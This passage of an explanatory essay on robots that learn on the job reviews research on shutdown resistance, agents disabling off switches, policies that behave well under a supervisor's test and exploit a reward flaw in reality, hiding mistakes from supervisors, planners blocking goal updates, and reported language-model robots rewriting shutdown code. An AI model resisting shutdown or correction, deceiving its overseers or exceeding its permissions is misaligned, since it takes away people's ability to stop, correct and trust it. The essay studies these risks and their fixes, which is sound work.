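A packer that permanently lost something once in 1,000 cartons would have a 53% chance of completing a 640-carton shift. Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that learners without resets inevitably get trapped, but this is true only if the risk never falls below some fixed level. A learner that became careful quickly enough could keep working indefinitely.

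MoReFree came close to this in another of its simulations, where an object must reach a target beyond a region that pulls it in. The object often got trapped during exploration, but the final policy moved it across the region fast enough to escape every time. The researchers describe this as something the policy discovered, so the avoidance may well be emergent. But it needn't involve foresight beyond the current attempt, because a trapped object also fails to reach the current target. In the same test, versions of Leave No Trace and RISC got trapped more often as the region grew.

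The researchers also built a "shield", a network that estimates the robot's chance of getting back to its start and overrides the policy when that estimate is too low. When the trap was a quarter of its maximum size, the shield cut trapped trials from 63% to zero and doubled success to 50%. At three-quarters size, it hardly helped. With an ideal shield, which had exact information about which states were recoverable, the robot was never trapped at any size, but it also never reached the target at the two largest sizes, so avoiding every irreversible mistake can prevent a robot from doing its job. On the tabletop, even the ideal shield couldn't save an object that was already sliding toward the edge, because the arm couldn't get in front of it. At a packing station, a raised rim around the bench might help more than a policy that has learned to protect its workspace.

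### Do penalties teach robots to avoid trouble or people?

Developers want robots to ask for help when they get stuck, but not too often. The obvious solution is a penalty, and its effect depends on exactly what it penalizes.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, penalise the trouble. In their method, PAINT, a movement that keeps the robot in a recoverable state earns the ordinary reward. A movement into an irreversible state earns slightly less than the worst ordinary reward, and so does every step after that. The learning rule therefore gives such a movement the fixed value

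(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the worst ordinary reward and ε the extra penalty. This is the value of being stuck forever. A person may in fact arrive a minute later, but that doesn't change the figure, so the policy gains nothing by summoning people or by keeping them away. A separate classifier predicts when the robot is stuck and makes the call.

People train that classifier by marking which states were recoverable. They don't need to check every state, because all states after an irreversible one are also irreversible until somebody resets the scene. They can check the middle of the record, discard the half whose answer is now clear, and repeat. For 20,000 steps, this takes about 15 checks. On simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

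Telrandhe and Sharma put a price on the call itself. Their proposed scheduler would earn 1 for a success minus a weighted cost for time, joint movement and each human intervention. They haven't yet run it on the arm, but they replayed its decision rule on logs from their two fixed policies. After a failure, the rule asks for help only if

(chance of success after a reset − chance of success now) × 50 > λ × 8.8

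Here 50 is the seconds of robot time a success takes, 8.8 is the seconds a reset takes, and λ is the value of a second of the person's time relative to the robot's. With λ at 1, a reset has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. The estimated benefit was negative at all ten decision points in the logs, so the rule never triggered a request for help. That was sensible, because the robot placed the cube successfully 62% of the time straight after a failure, compared with 60% overall. A simpler rule, which triggered a request after two failures in a row, had led to some unnecessary ones.

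λ can also be set too high. By the same arithmetic, if λ were above 5.7, help would have to improve the chance of success by more than 100 percentage points, so a robot following the rule would never ask for it, even if success was impossible without help and certain with it. If its cube was on the floor, the robot would stay stuck.

The two grasps give a similar result. Suppose a person always retrieves a lost item when called, and each call reduces the arm's reward by c. The fast grasp now earns 0.9 − 0.1c per attempt on average, and the careful one still earns 0.8, so the careful grasp is better whenever c is above 1, even if the learning rule doesn't look ahead. But once an item is on the floor, the arm must either call and lose c or earn nothing more. With γ at 0.9, being able to continue with the careful grasp is worth 8. If c is between 1 and 8, the arm learns to avoid losing items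 but still call when it loses one. If c is higher, it learns not to call.

Penalising the robot whenever a person steps in, whether or not it asked for help, would be riskier. The robot could reduce the penalty by making fewer mistakes, but also by making them harder to see. If the packer's supervisor intervenes when an item is visible on the floor, the packer could avoid the penalty by pushing the item under the bench. PAINT avoids this incentive by penalising the irreversible state, although it still relies on people to recognise such states correctly.

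A robot that valued its practice space might go further and keep people out of it. The records from FIND list 30 human interventions: 21 for objects in awkward positions, 7 for objects the robot couldn't separate and 2 for objects out of reach. None involved an arm obstructing a person, but the list covers only interventions to restore the scene, so it doesn't test whether the robot would guard its space. The robot hand trained by Gupta and colleagues practised for 60 hours without any intervention, so it had no opportunity to learn how people affect its rewards.

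In most of this research, people also *help* the robot earn reward. They bring back lost objects and separate stuck ones, so a learner that counted later rewards would have a reason to welcome their visits. Guarding would make sense only if people often made later rewards smaller, for example by taking items away. (Switching the robot off would have the same effect, which is why resistance to shutdown raises a similar question.)

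Researchers could test for guarding directly by having a person regularly remove items from one side of a bench while an arm practises there. One version would train on a return that continues past each visit, and the other on a return that stops when the person arrives. If only the first learned to move items away from that side before the person arrived, it would have learned to protect its supply of work from a person. If both versions favoured the same side of the bench, there would be some simpler explanation.

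## When would a learned objective give a robot reason to protect itself or avoid changes?

Switching off the packing robot would end its later rewards, and so would taking away the items it practises with. The last step of the argument for persistent objectives is that this gives the robot a reason to resist. Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that capable systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals, because the same few things help with nearly any goal.

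Suppose the packer's goal is to pack as many cartons as possible this year. It can't pack while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. It needs electricity and items to pack, so it has a reason to secure both. If somebody gives it a different goal in June, it will pack fewer cartons from then on, so it also has a reason to keep its present goal. It has these reasons even without an instinct for survival. Nick Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that some aims are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

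The thesis leaves open how far ahead a goal must reach before these reasons appear, and whether training produces systems that act on them.

### What the power theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for idealised agents that follow optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible in a world with a finite number of states. Turner later wrote the essay arguing that trained systems need not seek reward.

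A robot might be able to switch off permanently or stay running permanently at any one of three stations. If each of these four conditions has a different reward, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximises its average reward does best by staying on.

The theorem generalises this count. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Whenever switching off is best, swapping the off state's reward with a station's makes staying on best. Staying on is therefore best in at least as many arrangements as switching off, and usually in more when there are several stations. This follows from the layout of the world, because switching off leaves the robot in one state permanently when it could have reached many by staying on.

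They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. The first factor converts the return into an amount per step. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A state with immediate access to three stations has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three such rewards.

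An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because seeking power is a detour for the rest.

### How the discount changes the result

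The discount factor γ determines how much the later options count. Suppose that switching off pays its reward immediately, while the stations are n steps further away and the robot collects random rewards on the way. With all rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that switching off is optimal works out as

1/2 − γⁿ/4

If a robot acts 30 times a second and the stations are four minutes away, n is 7,200. With γ at 0.99, the chance is almost exactly 50%, so the extra options give the robot no tendency to stay on. With γ at 0.9999, the chance is 38%, and for a robot that maximises average reward it is 25%.

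The shutdown theorem covers only the last case, average reward. Turner and colleagues also prove results for every discount rate γ, but those results require the environment to have exact symmetries, a condition they call hard to satisfy. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to seek power when γ is close to 1. How close γ has to be depends on how many steps separate the robot from its options.

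A deliberately chosen reward can give a robot reason to avoid shutdown, as a reward for cartons packed per year does. A common objection to counting arrangements is that nobody draws a robot's reward at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify a good reward function, and that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. When the objective is known, it is better to examine it directly than to count arrangements.

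The theorem seems more useful when the objective is unknown, for instance when training has produced a goal that differs from the reward. Even then, training doesn't make all possible goals equally likely. Trained policies are also rarely optimal, and real robots sense only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies, but they haven't proved it.

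### What a learner makes of the stop button

Whether a robot learns to avoid interruptions can depend on its learning rule as well as its reward and discount. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry one in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and brings it in. A trip outside therefore earns the robot 0.5 on average, less than it earns by sorting, so it has a reason to stay indoors even though its owner would rather it fetched boxes.

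Their solution is to make the stop command take over the robot's choice of action for a while. The learner then records that it stood still, as if it had chosen to. What it learns from this depends on how it estimates the value of going outside. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both add the reward r to a discounted estimate of what comes next:

- Q-learning: target = r + γ × (value of the best action available next)
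- Sarsa: target = r + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

With γ close to 1 and each trip treated separately, carrying a box once outside is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the 1 to update its estimate for going out, so the robot continues to prefer going outside. Q-learning also learns that standing still earns nothing, but this doesn't lower its estimate for going out. Sarsa uses 1 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate falls to 0.5 and the robot comes to prefer sorting.

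Now suppose the robot could disable its stop button for a penalty of 0.1. Under Sarsa, a trip with the button disabled is worth 0.9, more than either sorting or an ordinary trip, so the robot has a reason to disable it. Under Q-learning, disabling the button reduces the value of a trip from 1 to 0.9, so the robot has no reason to do it.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing its update after an interruption to use an action sampled from the robot's own policy instead of the one the stop command forced. They prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa end up acting as if they would never be interrupted again. They also show that a weaker version of this property is possible for an ideal learner that can master every deterministic computable world, though it is too demanding for any real computer. A highly capable learner therefore doesn't have to resist interruption.

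The proofs rely on conditions that a factory might not accept. The learner has to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the stop command can't always work at first. In one version, the chance that it works in a given state is

1 − c/√n

where n is the number of visits to that state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, one stop command in 100 would still fail after 10,000 visits. No sensible firm would build that into an emergency stop. An arm with a stop that always works may learn less about the situations in which people stop it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

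Scheduled stops raise a different problem, because a learning robot that expects no interruption won't prepare for one. For example, a packing robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. for an update should finish its carton first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### Learners that ignore damage as well as supervision

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to anything that makes an agent's executed action differ from the one it chose, including safety limits, human takeovers and physical damage. It compares four methods in small grid worlds and similar toy problems.

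In one world, an agent had to reach a goal, but a supervisor might stop it on the way unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its movements then became random. The whisky represents self-damage, such as a knock that leaves the packer's gripper unreliable.

In the third problem, the agent could exploit a flaw in the reward. It could work in a simulation, where doing the task properly earned 0 and exploiting the flaw earned 1, or in reality, where the same choices earned 2 and 3. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent got −3.

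| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | What it does about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit it in reality and gets caught |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to exploit it in reality and gets caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Stays in the simulation and exploits it there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits it in reality |

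Evolution strategies test many variations of a policy and move toward those that get the most reward. This method found the policy with the highest total reward, which was also the most deceptive. The policy only had to make three choices, so it can't have contained an elaborate plan to fool anyone, and selection for total reward was enough to make it deceptive.

The methods differ in whether the quantity they optimise includes the effects of the override. Earlier researchers had suspected that the difference lay in whether a method learns from its own current behaviour ("on-policy") or can learn about a different policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this doesn't explain the difference, because modified Sarsa learns on-policy and matches Q-learning.

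These tests showed a trade-off: the agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because their learning methods ignored both kinds of change to their actions. Engineers can sometimes make a robot treat the two differently by choosing which action to record. If the packer's log lists the movement that the policy requested when the gripper is damaged, Q-learning treats the damage as part of the environment and can learn to avoid it. If the log lists the forced action during a human stop, Q-learning ignores the stop. With these choices reversed, the arm would ignore damage to its gripper and could learn to keep its supervisor from reaching the button.

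The convergence proofs apply to learners that store each value in a table, and they may not hold for large neural networks. Developers can still use them to decide what to check in their code. A fleet operator who keeps whichever policy has the best weekly output is also selecting for total reward, including the effects of interruptions. This favours policies that people stop less often, even if the only reason is that their mistakes are harder to notice.

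### When would a robot protect its present goal?

Omohundro's argument covers changes of goal as well as shutdown. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine when this argument holds. They imagine an agent that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its owner wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits its owner, the owner corrects the program. The agent can also alter the program directly.

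An ordinary reward maximiser has no reason to preserve its present reward function. Its best plan is to change the program so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and then collect everything. An agent protects its goal only if it judges future results with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

Even these agents preserve their goal only if their planning takes into account how a change would affect their later behaviour. Suppose the packer's planner scores plans by the number of cartons packed, and tonight's update will make it handle items more gently. It packs 640 cartons a day now and would pack 500 after the update. Blocking the update would take time, so it would pack 20 fewer cartons today.

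| How the planner looks ahead | Cartons if it allows the update | Cartons if it blocks the update | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts today only | 640 | 620 | Allow |
| Counts two days and predicts its gentler behaviour | 640 + 500 = 1,140 | 620 + 640 = 1,260 | Block |
| Counts two days but assumes that it will go on packing for speed | 640 + 640 = 1,280 | 620 + 640 = 1,260 | Allow |

Only the second planner has a reason to protect its goal. The third looks just as far ahead but plans as though its later actions will serve its present goal, so the update makes no difference to its plans. In the rocks example, the second planner avoids its owner and gathers rocks, while the third accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of Sarsa may naturally resemble the second planner, and Q-learning the third.

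These results also assume that the reward function doesn't affect the world directly, for example by making other people believe that the robot will cooperate. They assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function will be later. For the second kind of agent, they also assume that changes to the function don't reveal anything useful about the world. If the packer could learn about next week's stock from how its owner reacted to a faulty reward program, it might have a reason to alter the program just to see the reaction.

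Everitt and colleagues point out that an indifferent agent, which doesn't protect its reward function from its owner, won't protect it from accidents either. Another design has the agent treat the owner's feedback as evidence about what the owner wants. This agent has a reason to seek corrections, and in the example it visits its owner as soon as possible. But it might seek information too forcefully, or ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

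Most of this analysis doesn't apply to a direct policy that turns images into movements, because such a policy doesn't use a reward function to choose its actions. The analysis could apply to a planner with an explicit reward formula, but only if the planner's world model includes the update process.

### What a closed episode removes

Ending the reward at the end of an episode is another way to remove reasons for self-protection, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, work out what this would take for an extremely capable agent. They describe a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's messages, replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0. Their argument has four steps:

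1. The agent chooses actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then, all the rewards for the episode have been given.
4. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase the reward that the agent is trying to maximise.

The third step has a gap because the agent might suspect that the reward values stored in the computer's memory are what count. As with the packer's photograph, ordinary experience doesn't rule this theory out. An agent that held it could try to trick the operator into starting some outside process that later altered the memory.

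Cohen and colleagues address this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a theory in which outside events affect the rewards needs more memory than one that covers only the room. They also assume that the agent considers the correct theory among others, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, they prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably eventually stop pursuing any goals outside the room. The proof doesn't cover early episodes, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

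A packing arm's episodes are short, at 45 seconds per carton, but it moves objects among people rather than in a sealed room. Because each episode ends with the carton, the arm has no reason to protect next month's electricity supply, but it can still lose its reward because of something that happens during the episode. If a technician reaches for the stop button while the lid is half closed, an arm that pursues the reward for that carton has a reason to keep the technician away for a few more seconds. Giving the arm the reward it would probably have earned without the interruption might remove that reason, although the estimate of that reward would have to be accurate.

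An episode boundary also doesn't restrict the methods a robot uses during the episode. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a cyber evaluation, so an agent can use harmful methods even in a bounded task. A packing firm would still need force limits, barriers and a stop button outside the policy's control.

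### Reward for staying charged, or a limit on running down?

Designers sometimes want a robot to look after itself, since one whose battery dies in an aisle is a nuisance. They can reward it for staying charged or forbid it to let its battery run too low.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed as a theory of animal behaviour, takes the first approach. The learner has a target for each internal quantity and earns reward for moving closer to it. With battery level h and target h*, a simple version is

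reward = |h* − h before| − |h* − h after|

If the target charge is 80%, charging from 40% to 60% adds 20 to the robot's reward, and falling back to 40% subtracts 20. The robot can't increase its total reward by draining and recharging its battery, because the losses cancel the gains or, with discounting, slightly outweigh them.

This reward still applies when there are no orders. If the robot's horizon is long enough, it has a reason to keep access to its charger and to object when somebody unplugs it. But it doesn't necessarily have a reason to resist the off switch, because a robot switched off at 80% charge stays near its target and loses almost no reward. A reward for every hour of operation would give it that reason, since it would lose reward for each hour it was switched off.

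The roboticist Magnus Egerstedt takes the second approach in what he calls robot ecology, which treats survival as a constraint on the robot's work. In simplified form, the controller chooses the movement u that

minimises |u − u_task|² while keeping E ≥ E_return

Here u_task is the movement that the task calls for, E is the remaining charge and E_return is the charge needed to get back to the charger. Suppose a mobile packer uses 0.2% of its battery per metre and is working 40 metres from the charger, so it needs 8% to return. At 50%, the constraint doesn't alter the robot's movement, and extra charge has no value to the robot. Once the charge falls to 8%, the constraint rules out any movement that takes the robot farther from the charger.

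The constraint therefore gives the robot no reason to accumulate charge, and engineers can read and change the limit without retraining. However, the limit is stricter than a reward once it applies. A robot with a homeostatic reward might accept a low battery if it could handle enough cartons, but no number of cartons can outweigh a hard limit. The stop command has to rank above the limit, because otherwise the robot would set off for its charger after somebody had told it to stay put.

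Under such a constraint, the controller will sometimes override a learned policy's movements, so the choice of learning rule matters again. A robot using Q-learning might keep attempting trips that the controller blocks. One using a method that maximises total reward might learn to plan around the battery, or to exploit an error in the charge estimate. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a learner found inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions. A simple charge limit offers less to exploit than a neural network, which is a good reason to keep the limit simple.

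### Evidence from physical robots

The clearest physical demonstration of resistance to shutdown involves a language model that controlled a robot but did not learn on the job. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model's task was to patrol a room with a robot dog. It received images from the robot's camera and issued movement commands. Pressing a large red button in the room would shut the dog down on the next action.

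When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the code that carried it out. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only 10 physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it in simulation. Any robot whose language model can edit its shutdown code has this weakness, and designers can remove it by putting the stop mechanism where the model can't change it.

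Larger software experiments help explain why a model might do this. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. The models worked through a simple task and learned partway through that requesting the next question would trigger a shutdown. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. The rate of interference differed greatly between models, and the wording and placement of the instruction also affected it.

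The resistance might come from a wish to survive or from an attempt to finish the task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the second explanation for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read its reasoning in an environment that Palisade Research had created and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority. Ambiguous instructions can't explain every case, because other models resisted despite clear ones. But resisting shutdown to finish a task is what the instrumental convergence argument predicts, and it requires no goal that outlasts the task.

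*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports predictions that future systems will resist with catastrophic results. It adds that most of the findings for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

There is much less evidence about robots with learned movement policies. The studies of the FIND robot and the Neuromeka arms don't report that a robot obstructed anyone, but neither tested for it, and training didn't penalize the Neuromeka controllers for stops. The arm that Luo and colleagues trained against a flawed judge learned an unwanted habit, but it didn't learn to protect itself.

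Researchers could press the robot dog's shutdown button after the patrol had ended, when no task remained. If the model then allowed the shutdown, its earlier resistance probably served the patrol. If it still rewrote the code, that would be evidence of an objective that persists between tasks. A comparable test of a packing arm would need a policy that had learned from many interruptions, a safe way for the arm to delay the stop, and trials both while the arm is packing a carton and between cartons.

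## Can human-supervised updates between tasks supply the adaptation?

Several robot fleets now learn on the job while people label their attempts, correct their mistakes and reset their workspaces. They provide a practical test of the proposal to keep a robot's weights fixed during a task and update them afterwards. The systems differ mainly in how much human work they require, which has fallen quickly.

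### Learning from takeovers

A person who demonstrates packing rarely makes the robot's mistakes, so demonstrations seldom show how to recover from them. Interactive imitation adds the missing examples by recording human movements in situations the robot got itself into. In HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation), a 2019 method, a person watches the robot, takes control when it is about to fail and then hands control back. The policy learns to imitate what the person did.

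Sirius, a system that Huihan Liu and colleagues built in 2023, used this idea in repeated rounds of deployment. An operator watched the robot and took over when necessary. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy for the robot to use in the next. Training gave extra weight to the operator's corrections and little weight to the robot's movements just before a takeover, since those movements had probably made the takeover necessary.

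RECAP, the 2025 method behind Physical Intelligence's box-assembly results, also learns from attempts in which nobody intervenes. People label the outcomes, make some corrections and reset the scene. A value network then learns to predict the reward still to come, V, at each moment of an attempt. The advantage of a short run of movements compares the result with that prediction:

advantage = reward during the movements + V afterwards − V beforehand

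Suppose the packer receives a reward of −1 for each control step until it finishes. The network predicts that 900 steps remain when a 30-step movement starts and 840 when it ends. The advantage is −30 − 840 + 900 = 30, because the movement took 30 steps and brought the predicted finish 60 steps closer. RECAP marks high-advantage movements and human corrections as good, and trains the policy with these marks as an input. On the job, the policy always receives the "good" mark. The robots get new weights only after developers collect a batch of attempts and retrain the policy on it.

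*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, shortens the wait. Each robot uploads the data from an attempt as soon as the attempt ends, and a central computer continuously trains a shared policy. New weights typically reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and the robots install them between attempts. SOP can use different learning rules, and the researchers ran it with both HG-DAgger and RECAP. After three hours with ten robots, the HG-DAgger version succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts at restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People still made corrections and reset the scenes.

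### Learning While Deploying

Published in May 2026, *Learning while Deploying* describes a fleet of 16 two-armed AgiBot robots that shared one policy for eight tasks. Four robots handled four kinds of grocery restocking. The others worked in groups of three on making tea, juice or cocktails, or packing shoes. The update loop runs as follows:

1. A robot attempts a task. A person can take over, and the record then contains the person's movements in place of the robot's.
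2. The attempt ends in success, failure or a timeout, and only success earns a reward.
3. The robot uploads the attempt. In one eight-hour run, the median delay before it was available for training was 41 seconds.
4. Central computers update the policy and two value networks, using roughly equal amounts of old and new data.
5. After every 50 training steps, the computers publish the policy. It took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot, which loaded it between attempts.

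The value networks stay on the central computers, so a working robot has no prediction of reward to consult. One network estimates the value of a particular run of movements. The other estimates how values are spread among the recorded movements for the same situation, and the training target uses a high value from that spread:

target = reward + γ^H × (a high value from the spread H steps later)

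Suppose the records contain five ways to continue pouring tea, with values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.54. The system may use the 90th percentile (0.9) if the network's uncertainty is low, or the 75th (0.7) if it is higher. The robot can therefore aim for the better results in its records without guessing about movements that nobody has tried. When the researchers replaced the spread with a single number, the average score on the four long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

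This fleet's training target includes no future value once an attempt has ended, even through a timeout, so a movement gets no direct credit for making the next attempt easier. Without this cutoff, credit could easily extend to the next pot of tea, because the discount factor is 0.9999 per step.

The fleet averaged 0.95, compared with 0.85 for both HG-DAgger and RECAP and 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The system's own policy had already scored 0.88 after training on recorded data, before deployment. Four hours of deployment, or about 60 robot-hours, raised the score by 0.07 overall and by 0.12 on the long tasks.

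The average of 0.95 combines success rates for the grocery tasks with step-by-step scores for the long ones, in which evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, so it isn't the share of tasks completed. A robot that always failed one of seven steps would score 0.86 without ever finishing the job. The paper also gives no trial counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

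The comparison with the baselines partly reflects how much data each method could use. All of them used 337 hours of demonstrations, but the new system also had 316 hours of earlier attempts and deliberate exploration of failures. RECAP got twice as much new practice as the new system during the comparison, in two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. The fairest measure of what deployment added is the gain from 0.88 to 0.95, because both figures come from the same system.

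### Learning without new corrections

Collective Experience Learning, the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, removes the person who corrects the robot. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, first trained a policy for each task on demonstrations and HG-DAgger corrections. After that, the robots had to learn from their own attempts:

1. A robot attempts the task. An operator labels the result a success or a failure and resets the scene.
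2. A successful attempt goes into a shared store of recent successes.
3. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end. It searches the store for the ten successes that contain the most similar moments.
4. It gives the movements around those moments a higher priority in training.
5. The policy learns to imitate the stored successes, practising the high-priority movements more often.

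The priority of each short run of movements changes according to

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

where the overlap is 1 if the search picked the whole run and 0 if it picked none of it. Every run starts at 0.5. After two searches, a run that both picked has a priority of 2.27, and one that neither picked has a priority of 0.39. Training will use the first almost six times as often.

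The failures determine what the policy practises, so nobody has to diagnose them. The policy never imitates an attempt that an operator has labelled a failure, and the system has no network that predicts future reward.

The gain depends on the search. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the full method raised the success rate from the starting policy's 79.2% to 86.7%. Without the search, training the policy to imitate the fleet's successes lowered the rate to 64.2%.

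The researchers tested each policy 120 times, with 60 trials on each of two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | After fleet learning | RECAP | People operating the robot remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
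| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The gain on flowers is a single extra success, but the gains on the other tasks are too large to attribute to chance. Even so, 118 successes in 120 trials are consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 6%. At a station that closes 640 cartons a shift, that would mean about 3 to 38 failures per shift.

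The baselines had far less new data than the fleet. For phone packing, RECAP trained once, on 978 older attempts and 458 new ones, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a day. Larger fleets also collected more data, since every robot practised for the same time. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of many different robots from the benefit of more practice.

Another baseline, RLT, used reinforcement learning on one robot, with a person correcting it about 40% of the time. After about 40 attempts, or perhaps two hours of work, it packed phones successfully in 85.0% of trials. The new method needed 16 robots and seven or eight hours to reach 86.7% without corrections. A firm with few robots and skilled operators might well prefer RLT.

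### Who does what in each system?

| System | Who judges success | Who corrects the robot | Who resets the scene | What training changes | When robots get new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | People | People | People | A value network and the policy | After each batch of attempts |
| *SOP* | Depends on the learning rule | People | People | Mainly one shared policy | Between attempts, soon after an update |
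| *Learning while Deploying* | Each attempt gets a final label, from a source not reported | People | Not reported | Two value networks and one shared policy | Between attempts, after every 50 training steps |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Operators | Nobody, after the starting policy | Operators | One policy per task | After every 500 training steps |

In the last of these systems, "between tasks" is only roughly true. The policy runs on cloud servers that answer requests from many robots at different stages of their work. They load new weights during the run, so some robots probably switch policies partway through an attempt. A packing firm that wanted each carton packed under a single policy from start to finish would have to add that rule.

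### How quickly can people fix a problem?

SOP gives the clearest measurement. On grocery restocking, its researchers timed how long the shared policy took to reach 80% success:

| Robots | Time to reach 80% | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 253 minutes |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 287 minutes |

Four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one, although they used more robot time in total. The researchers call the speedup approximately linear, which seems overstated. Either one hour or three is quick enough for a warehouse that knows a day ahead which products will arrive.

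Practice on the robot's own mistakes was also far more efficient than general demonstrations. One policy's success rate rose from 57% to 61% with another 80 hours of demonstrations, but to 80% with three hours of learning with SOP instead.

These times don't include the work that came before. SOP began with about 160 hours of data covering its tasks, and the 96-robot fleet began with a policy that people had already corrected. The evaluation also used familiar kinds of work, so the figures show how quickly people can improve a policy that is already partly competent. If a floppy bag needed an entirely new motion, people would also have to demonstrate it, and none of these papers reports how long it takes to get from the first failure to a working fix.

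### How much of people's time does it take?

Corrections take a lot of human time. In the HG-DAgger data for the five tasks in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people controlled the robot for between 40% and 75% of the recorded time. For phone packing the figure was 58%, but it fell to 4.5% in the newer data collected for RECAP. Somebody also has to watch the robot to know when to take over, so the total human time is higher than these figures.

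Adding human supervision doesn't always help either. On phone charging, HG-DAgger's success rate stayed at 59% when the number of robots increased from four to eight. On stool assembly, it dropped from 80% to 63% when the number increased from eight to 16. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to monitor so many robots well. The quality of the corrections may also vary, since the success rates of six people who packed phones by remote control ranged from 25% to 95%.

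*Learning from Fleet Experience* doesn't report how many operators worked on the 96-robot run, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of their workload. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours, so operators had to provide about 15 labels and 15 resets per robot-hour. On average, 65 robots were moving at any time outside the lunch break, so each robot was idle for about 19 minutes of every hour. Recorded faults account for less than one of those minutes.

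If one person attended to each idle robot for the whole pause, this would take about 18 minutes of human work per robot-hour, or nearly one person for every three robots. The true figure could be lower, because some robots may have been waiting for a busy operator. People also monitored safety and repaired hardware. Removing corrections reduces the need for skilled work, but people still have plenty of ordinary work to do.

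A packing station could need fewer resets, because finished cartons leave and new ones arrive. Some labels might come from existing checks, such as a scale that detects a missing item. People would then spend most of their time on items the robot had dropped or damaged.

### Does the fix work elsewhere?

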